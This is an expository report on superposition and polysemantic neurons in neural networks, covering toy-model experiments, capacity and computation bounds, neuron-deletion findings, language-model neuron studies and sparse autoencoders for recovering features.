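Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension to see when the features would share it. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 to 0.01. For each setting, they trained ten networks and discarded the worst. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. When the researchers calculated the losses of the three solutions directly, the solution with the lowest loss changed abruptly at similar boundaries.

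In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution to a version of this case without the bias. He found a fourth outcome when both features are important and not very sparse: they point in the same direction, and the network cannot distinguish them. He also found that the solution changes gradually across some boundaries.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature takes up:

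Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length one, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature that shares its dimension with no other has a value of 1. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a value of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in the triangle above has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. As sparsity rose, the measured values clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Different shapes tended to occupy perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape.

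Elhage and colleagues thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was specific to their model. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) has since explained part of it. The paper proves that if the fractions add up to the number of dimensions, so no capacity is unused, the features must divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces. Each group forms a tight frame within its subspace, an even arrangement that reaches the overlap bound when all directions have the same length. Pairs, triangles, pentagons and the other observed shapes are all tight frames.

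The proof assumes that the network uses its full capacity. Ivanov and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally, but only in toy models. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, the fractions added up to nearly the number of dimensions, with a slight shortfall at high sparsity.

These results are for features that occur independently of one another, which real features rarely do. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always occur together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions where there was room. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. This agrees with *Zoom In*, which explains that a network can mix cars with dogs because the two seldom appear in the same picture. Shi and colleagues report that other correlated data lead to clusters and rings instead of the regular shapes, so those shapes are unlikely to appear unchanged in real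 networks.

### Which features get their own neuron

The networks described so far have no privileged basis, so it makes no sense to ask what a single coordinate of *h* means. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that *h* = ReLU(*Wx*). They used ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each setting they show, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

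| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 neurons store 3 features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 neurons store 5 features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 neurons store 6 features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | None | 5 neurons store 8 features |
| 0.04 or less | None | Each of the 10 features has its own pair of neurons |

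Neurons with one meaning and mixed neurons can exist in the same layer. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share two neurons. As features become rarer, fewer have their own neuron. In the last row every neuron is mixed, but the code is still orderly because five neurons form exactly ten pairs.

Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this model. The task is only to copy the features, so the hidden ReLU hinders the network. With more features or a hidden bias, the network learns to avoid the ReLU's effect. They therefore turned to a task that needs the ReLU, outputting the absolute value of each feature, with feature values now ranging from −1 to 1. Because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), the obvious solution uses two neurons for each feature, so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 features. They gave the network 100 features,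 each 0.8 times as important as the one before.

When features were present at least 30% of the time, each neuron represented one feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a few highly mixed neurons represented many of the less important features, while the most important ones mostly kept neurons of their own. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly mixed. The same network can therefore give common or important features their own neurons and represent the rest with shared neurons, which may be why some neurons in real networks are much easier to interpret than others.

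Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, but its weaker activations have mixed causes. If real neurons work the same way, anyone who looks only at the images that activate them most will overestimate how selective they are.

Elhage and colleagues also traced how the network controls interference between two features in the same neuron. One neuron had input weights of 2 for the first feature and −1/2 for the second, with output weights of 1/2 and 2, so each feature's input and output weights multiply to a size of 1. The first feature then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output for the second, while the second contributes only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to the output for the first. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second feature's output, which would otherwise be far too high, and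 pushes it below zero, so the final ReLU sets it to zero.

In the sparsest toy networks, no single neuron has one meaning, yet what the layer represents can be described completely and readably in terms of features. So a layer can have readable features even when its neurons are unreadable. But Elhage and colleagues knew the description in advance because they had chosen the features, so their experiments leave open whether a language model has such features and whether anyone could find them.

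### Mixed neurons without superposition

Elhage and colleagues define superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition from a 2026 paper by Prieto and co-workers. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Every feature's direction overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- A single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error.

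The first condition rules out cases in which neurons are mixed but the features don't interfere. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. If the features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to only one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both neurons respond to both features. When only one feature is present, with value 1, the activations equal that feature's direction.

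The inner product of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so they are still perpendicular. Projecting the activations onto either direction gives that feature's exact value, whatever the value of the other, and reversing the rotation restores the original neurons. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the features do not interfere with each other and are not in superposition. The rotation also does not make room for a third feature.

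If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Otherwise each feature would need its own neuron, and there wouldn't be enough. But mixed neurons can also have other causes, so finding them isn't enough to show superposition. To establish superposition, a researcher has to show that the features' directions overlap and that the features can still be recovered, neither of which can be determined from a list of what activates a neuron.

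The second condition excludes directions that overlap too much for the features to be recovered. It also means that whether a layer has superposition can depend on which decoders we allow. In the one-dimensional example, the layer holds two recoverable features if we allow a ReLU, but none in superposition if we allow only a linear readout and require accuracy above 50%.

The definition takes the directions as given, which is reasonable in a toy model, where we can look them up in *W*. In a trained language model, researchers first have to assume that features correspond to directions, and then estimate those directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption fails for some features. Some quantities vary along curves, for example, and some concepts take up several dimensions.

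### How many features fit

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. People often cite this to suggest that a layer could hold a practically unlimited number of features, but the main limit is how many features are present at the same time. The layer has to keep sums of directions distinct, and sums can collide even when the directions are spread as far apart as possible, as the example of three directions in the plane shows.

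Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be on at once if the toy model's readout, ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), is to identify exactly which ones are on. Each feature is either on or off. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every two directions have an inner product of either 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are on, the reading for each of them is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, and the reading for a feature that is off is at most 3/7. A bias that sets the threshold between these two values always gives the right answer. With four features on, the lowest reading for a feature that is on is 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, and the highest for one that is off is also 4/7, so the guarantee fails. The paper proves that these worst cases occur, so three is the exact limit.

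Most combinations of features are easier to read out than the worst one. In the same illustration, the readout correctly identifies a set of six features. In general, the number of active features the readout can handle in the worst case grows roughly as the square root of *m*, but if the active features are chosen at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to about *m* / log *d* of them. This result requires evenly spread directions with small overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues choose the directions by design or at random, so they don't prove that training finds good ones.

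This also limits the total number of features. If each of the *d* features is present with a fixed probability *p*, about *pd* are present at once, and this number grows as features are added. Elhage and colleagues had made a similar point in 2022: at a fixed sparsity, the number of features a layer can store grows in proportion to its width, although the ratio of features to width can be very large if features are very rare. Exponential growth is possible only if the number present at once stays small.

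These limits depend on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that if *k* features can be present at once, a single linear readout needs a width that grows almost as fast as *k*² to be accurate for every such combination. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with *h* needs a width roughly proportional to *k*, if the directions are suitable. This search is the basis of sparse coding, which researchers use to recover features. The next layer of a network can compute only weighted sums and a simple nonlinearity, so it may be unable to recover a feature that a researcher can find by searching.

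*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that superposition is the best solution when features are sparse enough, which the work above does not establish. The proof uses a slightly different model, in which an odd power, such as the cube, replaces the final ReLU, and feature values are equally likely to be positive or negative. Without overlap, the largest possible reduction in loss is proportional to *pm*. With a cube and overlapping directions, it is proportional to *pm*³, a gain of order *m*². This result requires more than *m*³ features, each present with a probability *p* below about 1/*m*³. With ten dimensions (*m* = 10), that means over a thousand features, each present less than once in a thousand inputs. For more common features, there is still a gap between the paper's upper and lower bounds, and the proof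 doesn't cover the ReLU that Elhage and colleagues used.

### Computing takes more room than storing

Networks have to compute new features from old ones as well as store them. For example, a network might compute the logical AND of "dog" and "beach" to get a feature for "dog on a beach", which is on exactly when both are on. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) compared how many neurons a layer needs to store *N* such features and to compute them. If only a few are on at once, a layer can store them with a number of neurons proportional to log *N*, but computing them takes at least on the order of √(*N* log *N*) neurons. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 neurons to store them and at least about 4,500 to compute them.

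The number of neurons needed to compute *N* features has a lower bound because the weights must encode which features to compute. Suppose a network design can produce *N* outputs in any order, depending on its weights. Each of the *N*! possible orders needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(*N*!) bits, which is roughly *N* log *N*. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast. A layer of *m* neurons connected to another of the same size has *m*² weights, so with a fixed number of layers, *m* must be at least on the order of √(*N* log *N*). Storing features avoids this limit because the weights don't have to encode how each feature depends on others.

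Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that computes the ANDs with overlapping inputs and outputs and comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. A layer of *m* neurons can therefore still compute up to roughly *m*² / log *m* features, which is far more than it has neurons but not exponentially many. They conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes. *Compressed Computation* (2025) infers from the gap between storing and computing that networks are under strong pressure to fit their computations into as few neurons as possible.

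The lower bound applies to a design that has to handle every task in a family, and a single fixed task can need a smaller network. Shi and colleagues give the example of a construction by Hänni and co-workers that computes the AND of every pair of *d* features with a width of roughly √*d*. There are about *d*²/2 pairs, so this is well below Adler and Shavit's bound. The results are compatible because the list of all pairs is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to encode a choice among many possible lists. Hänni and co-workers also showed that a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair from suitable random layers. Being able to read out an AND from a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it or uses it.

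There is less evidence about whether ordinary training produces computation in superposition. The absolute-value networks learned to share neurons, but a later example turned out to be misleading, according to Shi and colleagues. In 2025 Braun and co-workers trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

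In 2026 Bhagat and co-workers found that the network's fixed random embedding had added a linear mixture of the features to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the task without the mixture. A network trained with the usual squared error handled half the features and dropped the others. One trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Nobody has yet proved for which tasks and losses training will find a solution of this kind.

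## Whether superposition explains the earlier findings

The sparsest toy networks have no neuron with a single meaning, although every feature in them is readable. One argument is that superposition proves the sceptics right about neurons. On this account, real layers represent more features than they have neurons, so they spread most features over many neurons. Deleting one neuron would then remove only a little of each feature, and the neuron's apparent selectivity would be a poor guide to what the network loses. If so, the experiments of 2013 to 2020 measured the effects of superposition before anyone had a theory of it.

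### Deleting one neuron out of 25

Suppose a layer represents a feature along a direction with a weight of 0.2 on each of 25 neurons and 0 on the rest. When only this feature is present, with value 1, each of the 25 neurons has activation 0.2, and the reading along the direction is 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. Deleting one of these neurons removes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4% of the reading. If the feature has a neuron to itself, deleting that neuron removes the entire reading. In general, for a direction of length one, deleting a neuron removes a fraction of the reading equal to the square of the feature's weight on that neuron.

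A loss of 4% may have no effect. If a later neuron responds whenever the reading is above 0.5, it will keep responding until 13 of the 25 are deleted. This resembles the experiments in which single deletions hardly mattered but accuracy eventually collapsed as deletions accumulated.

In superposition, however, the same neuron also carries parts of other features. Suppose 100 neurons store 400 features, each spread evenly over 25 neurons. The average neuron then takes part in 400 × 25 / 100 = 100 features, and deleting it removes 4% of each. The total loss equals four whole features, compared with one in a layer where each neuron stores a single feature of its own. Superposition spreads the damage over many features but doesn't reduce the total, so deleting a neuron is harmless only if later layers tolerate many small errors.

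The 4% figure doesn't depend on superposition. Four features can share four neurons without superposition if they lie along the perpendicular directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Deleting any one neuron still removes 25% of each feature. If features survive a deletion, that is therefore evidence that the layer spreads them across neurons, whether or not it has more features than neurons.

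Redundancy, in which several neurons do the same job, may also explain some of the earlier findings. Leavitt and Morcos give it as the reason single neurons are a poor guide to networks. Redundancy requires more neurons than the network needs, whereas superposition is a response to having too few, so the two explanations are nearly opposite. In Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, most neurons in one layer were redundant, so that layer was probably under little pressure to pack features together.

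By the same arithmetic, deleting a random direction in a layer of 256 neurons reduces a feature's reading by about 1/256, or 0.4%, on average. Deleting a neuron has the same average effect, but the loss can vary widely between neurons. If a feature is spread evenly over 25 neurons, deleting one of them reduces the feature's reading by 4%, while deleting any of the other 231 has no effect. Zhou's team found that deleting a neuron lowered accuracy in the worst-affected class more than deleting a random direction did, which suggests that the information the worst-affected classes depend on was concentrated in relatively few neurons. This is an inference, since a class's accuracy need not follow the reading of any one feature. But a 4% loss in each of many features seems unlikely to lower accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points without affecting most other classes.

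### Important features may keep their own neurons

In the toy models, when features are moderately sparse, the most important ones tend to keep their own neurons and the less important ones share, so the models don't predict that selective neurons are unimportant. Scherlis and colleagues found a related pattern in a different toy model, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). Many features in that model get either a full dimension, perpendicular to all the others, or none, depending on how important they are.

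According to Shi and colleagues, features of intermediate importance in that model share dimensions only if their kurtosis, E[*f*⁴] / E[*f*²]², is above 3. If a feature is present with probability *p*, and is +1 or −1 with equal probability when present, its kurtosis is 1/*p*. Such a feature can share dimensions only if it is present in fewer than a third of inputs, and even then the most important features keep dimensions of their own.

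If real layers work similarly, deleting some of the neurons with the clearest meanings should do considerable damage. DeepMind's finding that the most class-selective neurons mattered least on CIFAR-10 seems to conflict with this, but class selectivity doesn't measure how clear a neuron's meaning is. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and suggest that this is because high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. In the convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, class selectivity also rose with depth. If the index measured clarity of meaning, we would expect it to fall as neurons became more mixed. This comparison isn't conclusive because the networks differ, but it is a good reason not to treat a low class-selectivity score as a sign of superposition.

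Experiments on feature selectivity are a better test of the prediction. Ukita found that neurons selective for edge orientation mattered more than unselective ones in early layers, which fits the prediction well because edges are common and useful to almost every class. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 result in which deleting neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones. Neither result shows that the remaining features were in superposition. Nobody tested the networks in the 2018 deletion studies for superposition, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues still listed a statistical test for it among their open questions.

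### Which findings the theory predicts

The table separates findings that superposition predicts from those that are only consistent with it. "Inference" marks a connection that this report draws from the toy models and that the researchers did not propose themselves.

| Earlier finding | Relation to superposition | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Some neurons have several unrelated triggers | Predicted if features outnumber neurons | Olah and colleagues; Elhage and colleagues |
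| Clean and mixed neurons occur in one layer | Predicted at intermediate sparsity | Elhage and colleagues |
| Top images for random directions look coherent | Not predicted | Inference |
| Rotating AlexNet's neurons removes most concept detectors | Permitted | Inference |
| Class selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage | Permitted | Inference |
| Some neurons matter greatly to a few classes | Permitted, and expected if important features have their own neurons | Inference |
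| Networks that memorise labels are more fragile | Permitted | Inference |
| A penalty on class selectivity costs little accuracy | No clear prediction | Inference |

Elhage and colleagues compare their model with four observations about which neurons in real networks are polysemantic and where they occur. None of these observations concerns deletion, so anyone who uses the theory to vindicate the deletion studies is making an additional inference of their own.

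Superposition does not support the 2013 claim that random directions are as meaningful as neurons. If a layer stores features off the neuron axes, some directions other than neurons should be readable, but a random direction will almost certainly miss them. Even with a million features in 1,000 dimensions, the feature closest to a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with it. A better explanation for the 2013 finding is that it is easy to find a pattern in top examples. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and co-workers, who found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

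The rotation result rules out one extreme version of the theory, in which AlexNet spreads every feature evenly over the layer without regard to the neuron axes. In that case, rotation should have made little difference to the number of detectors, but it removed 80% of them. This loss is consistent with a layer where many features line up at least partly with neurons, and also with a layer that has no superposition at all.

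Superposition may explain why deleting neurons does more damage in memorising networks. A network that has to remember individual images may need more features, so each neuron would take part in more of them and deleting it would do more damage in total. This is close to Morcos and colleagues' suggestion that memorising uses more of a network's capacity. But their suggestion would also hold if the network simply had fewer spare neurons, and they didn't count features.

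The selectivity penalty is computed from class labels and doesn't measure how many features share a space, which is what superposition concerns. A network can satisfy the penalty by making individual neurons respond to several classes, even when it has neurons to spare. Good accuracy under the penalty therefore doesn't show whether the network had too few neurons for its features.

### Other causes of mixed neurons

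Superposition can explain polysemantic neurons, but so can other mechanisms. Bereska and Gavves list three explanations in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024): features that are perpendicular but not aligned with neurons, redundancy caused by noise during training, and superposition. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model.

The rotation example shows how perpendicular features can produce mixed neurons. A network may also mix its inputs because the calculation calls for it. One way to multiply two numbers is to use

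xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A network can approximate the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* with a few ReLU neurons each, and these neurons respond to both *x* and *y*. A researcher who varied one input at a time would call them polysemantic, although the layer has enough neurons to represent the two inputs separately. One could reply that the sum and the difference are the real features. In that case, whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on which properties we treat as features.

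Noise can also make neurons polysemantic. With dropout, a feature stored in one neuron disappears whenever training switches that neuron off, so spreading the feature over several neurons is safer. Each neuron then tends to carry parts of several features, even in a layer with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A fourth explanation is that features end up sharing a neuron by chance, which Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* They studied a toy network similar to Elhage and colleagues', but gave it at least as many neurons as features and added a penalty on the size of the weights. Their longer write-up, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how training narrows each feature down to one neuron. The reward for representing a feature pushes each of its weights up in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty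 pushes every weight down by the same amount, so large weights grow and small ones shrink to zero. The feature usually ends up on the neuron where its starting weight was largest, and the starting weights are random.

Two features sometimes start with the same winning neuron. With *m* neurons, the probability is 1/*m* for any pair of features, and *n* features form about *n*²/2 pairs. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one has to leave. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the final ReLU keeps the features apart and nothing pushes them to separate. This gives an expected number of mixed neurons of about

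n² / 4m

For 256 features and 256 neurons, the formula gives 64 mixed neurons. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 for every feature, it still gives 4. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found the formula fairly accurate.

The two features in such a neuron overlap completely, as an antipodal pair does in superposition, but the layer had enough neurons to represent them separately. Giving a layer as many neurons as there are features would in principle remove the need for superposition, but incidental mixing persists until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. To separate the features, Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training further, so that each copy might keep one feature. They do not report testing this.

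Their model is quite artificial. Every training example contains exactly one feature, so storing two features in opposite directions never adds to the network's error. One reader of the post predicted that mixing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes appeared together. The authors agreed that this needed testing, but thought that most unrelated features rarely appear together. They also acknowledged that practical networks seldom use the kind of penalty in their model.

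*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides further evidence that the course of training matters. In that study, networks that started training with negative biases ended up about as monosemantic as the best networks trained with a penalty on activations, and had a lower loss. At least some of the mixing in those models could therefore have been avoided without hurting performance.

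Adding neurons to a network tests more directly whether it mixes features because it has too few neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Kong and co-workers split neurons into several sparser ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. On logical tasks, the networks became less polysemantic and more accurate, and those with the most features per neuron gained the most. This supports the shortage explanation, but splitting neurons at random helped nearly as much, so the improvement may not have come from separating the right features.

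### Mixing that helps a later layer

Neuroscientists call a neuron's mixed responses "mixed selectivity", and their account of it is more favourable. Suppose an animal has to press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. If one neuron responds to the left light and another to the right, no weighted sum of their activations with a threshold can give the correct answer in all four cases. Adding a third neuron that responds only when both lights are on solves the problem, because the first two activations minus twice the third equal 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise.

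Shi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Rigotti and co-workers, who measured this effect in prefrontal cortex neurons. Nonlinear mixing increased the number of dimensions that the population's activity occupied across task conditions, which lets a linear readout separate more combinations. After the researchers enlarged the recorded population by resampling, its activity occupied the maximum possible number of dimensions. A simulated population with the same noise but no mixing occupied fewer.

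This mixing is nearly the reverse of superposition. The lever example uses three neurons for two lights so that a later neuron can compute something new from them, while superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions. Both produce neurons that respond to more than one thing. Mixing can also make the individual stimuli harder to recover. In Orhan and Ma's 2015 model, it did more harm in this way than halving the neurons' gain or doubling their noise relative to the average response. So whether mixing helps depends on whether the next stage has to recover the stimuli themselves or compute some function of them.

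*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposes that the brain may use superposition too. The researchers grouped similar patterns of activity in an image-recognition network and in recordings from a high-level visual area of the cortex. In both, the resulting directions were easier to interpret than individual neurons. This is evidence against neurons as the best units of analysis, but it doesn't establish superposition, because perpendicular features that don't line up with individual neurons would give the same result.

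### Word pairs and French text in language models

The clearest early evidence from language models comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, simple classifiers that may read only *k* neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 works well, a single neuron indicates the feature. Comparing it with probes that use a larger *k* shows how many neurons are needed.

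Language models split text into tokens, so a model receives "social security" as two separate words and has to derive their joint meaning. Gurnee and colleagues took 21 such pairs and looked for neurons that respond to a pair but not to either of its words without the other. They found many that distinguished a pair almost perfectly on the test data. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many different, unrelated phrases.

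Several of these mixed neurons together identified a phrase far more reliably than one alone. In an early layer of the billion-parameter model, three neurons responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, some more strongly, but these differed between neurons. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. Word pairs suit this kind of representation because only one pair can end at a given position in a text, so two pairs never interfere by being present together.

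A probe that needs several neurons isn't always a sign of superposition. A probe for athletes might combine one neuron for footballers with another for baseball players, each with a clear meaning. Such a combination can't explain the "social security" result, because all three neurons respond to the same complete phrase. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in early layers, as their idealised model of superposition predicts. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. These results are good evidence of overlapping, recoverable features in a real model, although the researchers did not count the features in a whole layer.

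Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to have a single meaning. One responded to French text, and another to the word "return" only in Go code. Deleting the French neuron from the smallest model raised its loss on French passages by an average of 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, deleting one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, so the largest may have more neurons with related functions.

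We would expect these neurons from the toy models if the language of a text is important enough to have its own neuron. As with the bed neuron, deleting them does selective damage that an average over all text would hide. Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that proving a neuron has only one meaning is extremely difficult. Their French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and any random sample could miss a very rare second trigger.

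In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to try to explain every neuron in GPT-2. They scored each explanation by how well a language model could predict the neuron's activations from it alone, and only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.5 out of 1. A low score has several possible causes, although people often cite this figure as evidence that language-model neurons are unreadable. The neuron may respond to several unrelated things, the explanation may be poor, or the neuron may track one thing that is hard to describe briefly. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond to heating and to the mixing of two gases, and might look polysemantic to anyone who had not studied physics. Evidence from 2026 gives more support to the view that neurons are readable units.

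Researchers have since measured mixing in other ways, and the results depend heavily on the measure. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class in a data set. The groups for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random groups of that size would share about 30% of their members, and neurons that are highly active on most text would be in both groups regardless of their meaning. Positive and negative film reviews also have much in common. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have unrelated meanings.

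A neuron that responds to "bank" in both "river bank" and "savings bank" may seem to store two concepts even if it only detects the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested for this confusion by comparing activity for 407 ambiguous words in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. Two uses of the same word with different meanings consistently activated more similar sets of neurons than two different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for same-word pairs and 0.076 for same-meaning pairs.

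Ait Hou and Hwa also deleted neurons that distinguished between a word's senses. In models with up to 345 million parameters, this changed the predictions three to five times as much as deleting the same number of random neurons or neurons that did not distinguish the senses. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much, and all the effects were small in absolute terms. This again suggests that selectivity for a feature can matter where selectivity for a class does not.

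Among the inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57% of pairs shared a word. But Ait Hou and Hwa had chosen ambiguous words for the test, so the share in ordinary text could be much lower. When they corrected the standard score for neurons that detect words, only about 10% of the polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 changed category, an estimate they consider conservative. Shared words also can't explain the early Pythia neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

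## Recovering features from mixed neurons by dictionary learning

If superposition causes neurons to mix features, the theory also suggests how to separate them. In the theory, each activation is the sum of a few feature directions from a much larger set. Researchers can therefore record millions of activations and look for a single set of directions that rebuilds every activation using only a few directions at a time. They call this search dictionary learning or sparse coding.

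*Zoom In* had suggested training networks with no mixed neurons in the first place. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report that they spent a long time on this idea at Anthropic before giving it up. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

Bricken and colleagues use a model with a single neuron, either on or off, to explain why training can favour neurons that respond to several features. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average cross-entropy is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between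 two words, and the average falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to separate the features in language models after training.

### From natural images to word senses

Sparse coding began as a theory of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. Their algorithm learned to describe natural images as weighted sums of basic patterns, using only a few at a time. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 2004) describes the learned patterns as localised, oriented and limited to a certain scale of detail, much like the stimuli that Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to most strongly. Olshausen and Field's follow-up,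 *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined the case that matters for superposition, in which there are more patterns than input dimensions.

In that work, the images were the data and the learned patterns stood for neurons. Interpretability researchers instead treat the neurons' activity as the data and the learned patterns as candidates for the features behind that activity.

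An early application to language concerned words with several senses. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses (clothing, a drawn match, the act of tying) would have if each were a separate word. In their model of text generation, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If a word has one sense in three quarters of its uses and another in the rest, its vector should be about 0.75 times the first sense's vector plus 0.25 times the second's.

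To test this, they created artificial ambiguous words by picking pairs of unrelated words and replacing both members of each pair with one new token throughout Wikipedia. They then made word vectors with GloVe, a standard method. The new tokens' vectors had an average cosine similarity with the predicted sums of 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

Infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the vector for "tie", so knowing that it is a sum does not identify its components. Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by decomposing the vectors for all the words at once. They required each word's vector to be a combination of a few vectors from a shared list of about 2,000. Because the list was much shorter than the vocabulary, each vector on it had to be used for many words. For example, a vector for clothing could help describe "tie", "shoe" and "jacket".

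### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms, then chose the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can handle billions of activations. It is also a fairly weak method, which they saw as an advantage because a stronger one might recover features that the model's own layers can't extract. An SAE computes each feature with one weighted sum and a ReLU, much as an MLP layer would.

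An SAE has a wide hidden layer, whose units are its latents. (Most of the papers call them features.) For an activation *x*, the encoder computes the activation of each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction the latent reads from and *b*ᵢ is its bias. The decoder gives each latent a direction *d*ᵢ of length one, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant *c*:

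x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these values to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Training uses no labels and does not account for the effect of the activations on the model's output.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and an SAE has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no bias terms. Someone has read the texts that activate each latent and labelled the latents "French", "legal" and "computer code". A French contract produces the activation (2, 1). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, 1 and −2. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). The SAE has split the activation into two latents, French with a strength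 of 2 and legal with a strength of 1.

Setting all three latents to 5 would give the same activation, since (5 − 3, 5 − 4) is also (2, 1). But the penalty would be 15λ instead of 3λ, so training favors the sparser description. When there are more directions than dimensions, different combinations of latents can give the same activation, and the sparsity penalty is used to choose between them.

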